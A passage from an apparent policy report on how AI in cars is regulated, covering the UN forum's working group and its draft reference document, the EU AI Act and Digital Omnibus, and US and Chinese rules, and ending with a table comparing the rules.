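The forum has also worked on AI directly, but so far without binding results. In June 2024 it adopted a set of considerations on AI in road vehicles, though members were cautious. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), the text began as a draft resolution and became a guidance document, and Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it.

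The considerations recommend that manufacturers validate AI before deploying it, and that a software update to an AI function should not significantly change a certified function unless the manufacturer goes back to the authority. What counts as significant is open to dispute. The retrained detector described earlier, which ignores shadows but may miss people in dark clothing, could still pass every approval test, and its manufacturer could then argue that the braking function had not changed significantly.

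In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an "AI management system". The authority would audit how a company handles data, training, testing and changes, without having to approve each new model. A company could then correct a dangerous flaw sooner. But a sound process can still produce a bad model, so for emergency braking it would be safer to also repeat the approval tests after every retraining.

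In November 2024 the UK pointed out that several UN regulations, including 79, 152 and 171, require a functional safety assessment, yet the UN has no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles*, 2024). An official who assesses emergency braking may therefore have to judge a learned detector without an agreed method. Most of the forum's members who spoke wanted a dedicated group. The US warned that a full regulatory framework would be premature while the technology was still developing.

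### The draft reference document

The forum set up a working group on AI in March 2025, mainly to produce a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. A draft from April 2026 defines AI-based systems as "connectionist systems trained using machine learning algorithms", which in practice means neural networks (GlobalAutoRegs). This definition is much narrower than the one in TR 5469, which can include a simple linear formula, and it excludes anti-lock brakes.

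The group has changed its mind about which uses to cover. In May 2026 its list gave priority to driving functions (perception, planning and motion control) but also included systems that assess the driver or occupants and systems that monitor the vehicle's components. In June the experts limited the main text to driving functions, according to the report of that session. By late August, an annex of examples included driver assessment and vehicle monitoring again (GlobalAutoRegs).

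Component monitoring should be included because a diagnosis can end up controlling the car, as in the brake-pump and battery examples. A July proposal that the group distinguish between different modes of AI use would help here. CITA, the association of vehicle inspection bodies, wants inspectors to be able to read the software version, the calibration of the sensors and the status of AI safety functions throughout a car's life.

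In April, the group's catalogue listed 23 risks, arranged by stage from specification to use on the road. They include poisoned training data, gaps in testing and "concept drift", in which real-world conditions change until the model's training no longer fits them. The international associations of car makers and suppliers, OICA and CLEPA, submitted a version with 14 risks (GlobalAutoRegs).

In June the two associations asked for further cuts and for more about AI's safety benefits. They wanted to drop the entry on systematic differences in performance and rely on a neighbouring one. An example of such a difference is a detector that misses far more scooter riders than pedestrians. Dropping the entry would do no harm if its content were kept. Their request to reduce the table of risk-management practices to the titles of standards is more serious, because a list of titles would be little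 help to an official who doesn't know how to assess a neural network.

A council of American car makers argued that the document should support later regulation without pre-empting it (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2026)). Germany and Japan instead proposed recommended requirements, with stricter safety measures for greater risks. The EU had insisted from the start that the group's results must not rule out binding rules later.

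The draft was unfinished when the group's mandate ran out in June 2026, so the forum extended the mandate by a year. A formal document is now due for the June 2027 session. Because the forum wants working documents 12 weeks in advance, the experts have to settle most of these disputes by about March 2027. The result will be a reference document, and authorities will still have to decide what evidence is enough. Sweden raised that point in March 2026, when it asked how approval authorities should assess AI (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025)).

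### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The definition does not depend on whether the AI acts or advises, since a learned collision warning fulfils a safety function just as emergency braking does. A voice assistant that can switch off the headlights of a moving car could also qualify, because a malfunction could endanger people.

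Under the EU AI Act, AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product can count as "high-risk", which normally brings duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Cars are largely exempt because the Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws among those to which most of its provisions don't apply directly. The Commission must, however, take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A car maker with an inaccurate pedestrian detector therefore wouldn't breach the AI Act's accuracy requirement, but vehicle law may eventually impose a similar one.

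In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the high-risk duties for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The delay hardly matters for cars, since those duties don't bind car makers directly. Another provision, more relevant to cars, would make it easier to test AI in products such as vehicles under real-world conditions.

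*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the EU's own rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It too regulates the driving system as a whole.

### The United States and China

The US voted for the global regulation but has no binding federal standard yet for how well an automated car must drive. NHTSA last issued guidance on automated driving in 2017 and is now rewriting it (*Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*). The new guidance will be voluntary, and possible chapters include safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. NHTSA is separately changing binding standards that assume a car has a steering wheel and pedals.

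As a result, a US manufacturer can put an automated car on the road without showing the federal government a safety case, although states may require permits. NHTSA mainly intervenes afterwards, through investigations and recalls like those of Cruise and Avride. New systems reach the road sooner, but other road users bear more of the risk while evidence about safety accumulates.

China's industry ministry is drafting mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that build on the global regulation, adding more specific technical requirements and provisions for user training and information (Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026)). The proposed start date is July 2027. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2, which would require systems to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes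 are on the road.

### The rules compared

| Rule | May the system act? | Who must supervise? | What evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking (UN Regulation 152, compulsory in the EU) | Yes | Driver, who can override | Track tests and a functional safety assessment |
| Emergency braking (US rule of 2024) | Yes | Driver | Track tests, including two for false activation; the manufacturer certifies the car |
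| Speed assistance (EU) | The manufacturer chooses between warning and intervening | Driver, who can override | Tests of speed-limit detection and of the system's response |
| Lane keeping (UN Regulation 79) | Yes, within steering limits | Driver, with hands on the wheel | Tests and a functional safety assessment |
| Combined steering and speed control (UN Regulation 171) | Yes | Driver, who must watch the road | Tests, a functional safety assessment and monitoring after sale |
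| Drowsiness and distraction warnings (EU; draft UN Regulations 182 and 183) | No, only warn | Driver, who decides how to respond | Tests of whether the warning comes when it should |
| Automated driving (UN Regulation 185, not yet in force; Global Technical Regulation 26) | Yes, it does all the driving | Nobody while it drives; at Level 3, a person must take over on request | Audited safety management, safety case, tests and monitoring after sale |
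| Levels 3 and 4 in China (draft) | Yes | As in the row above | As in the row above, with more detailed technical requirements |
| AI Act (EU) | Sets no separate limit for cars | Left to vehicle law | None directly; new vehicle rules must take its requirements into account |
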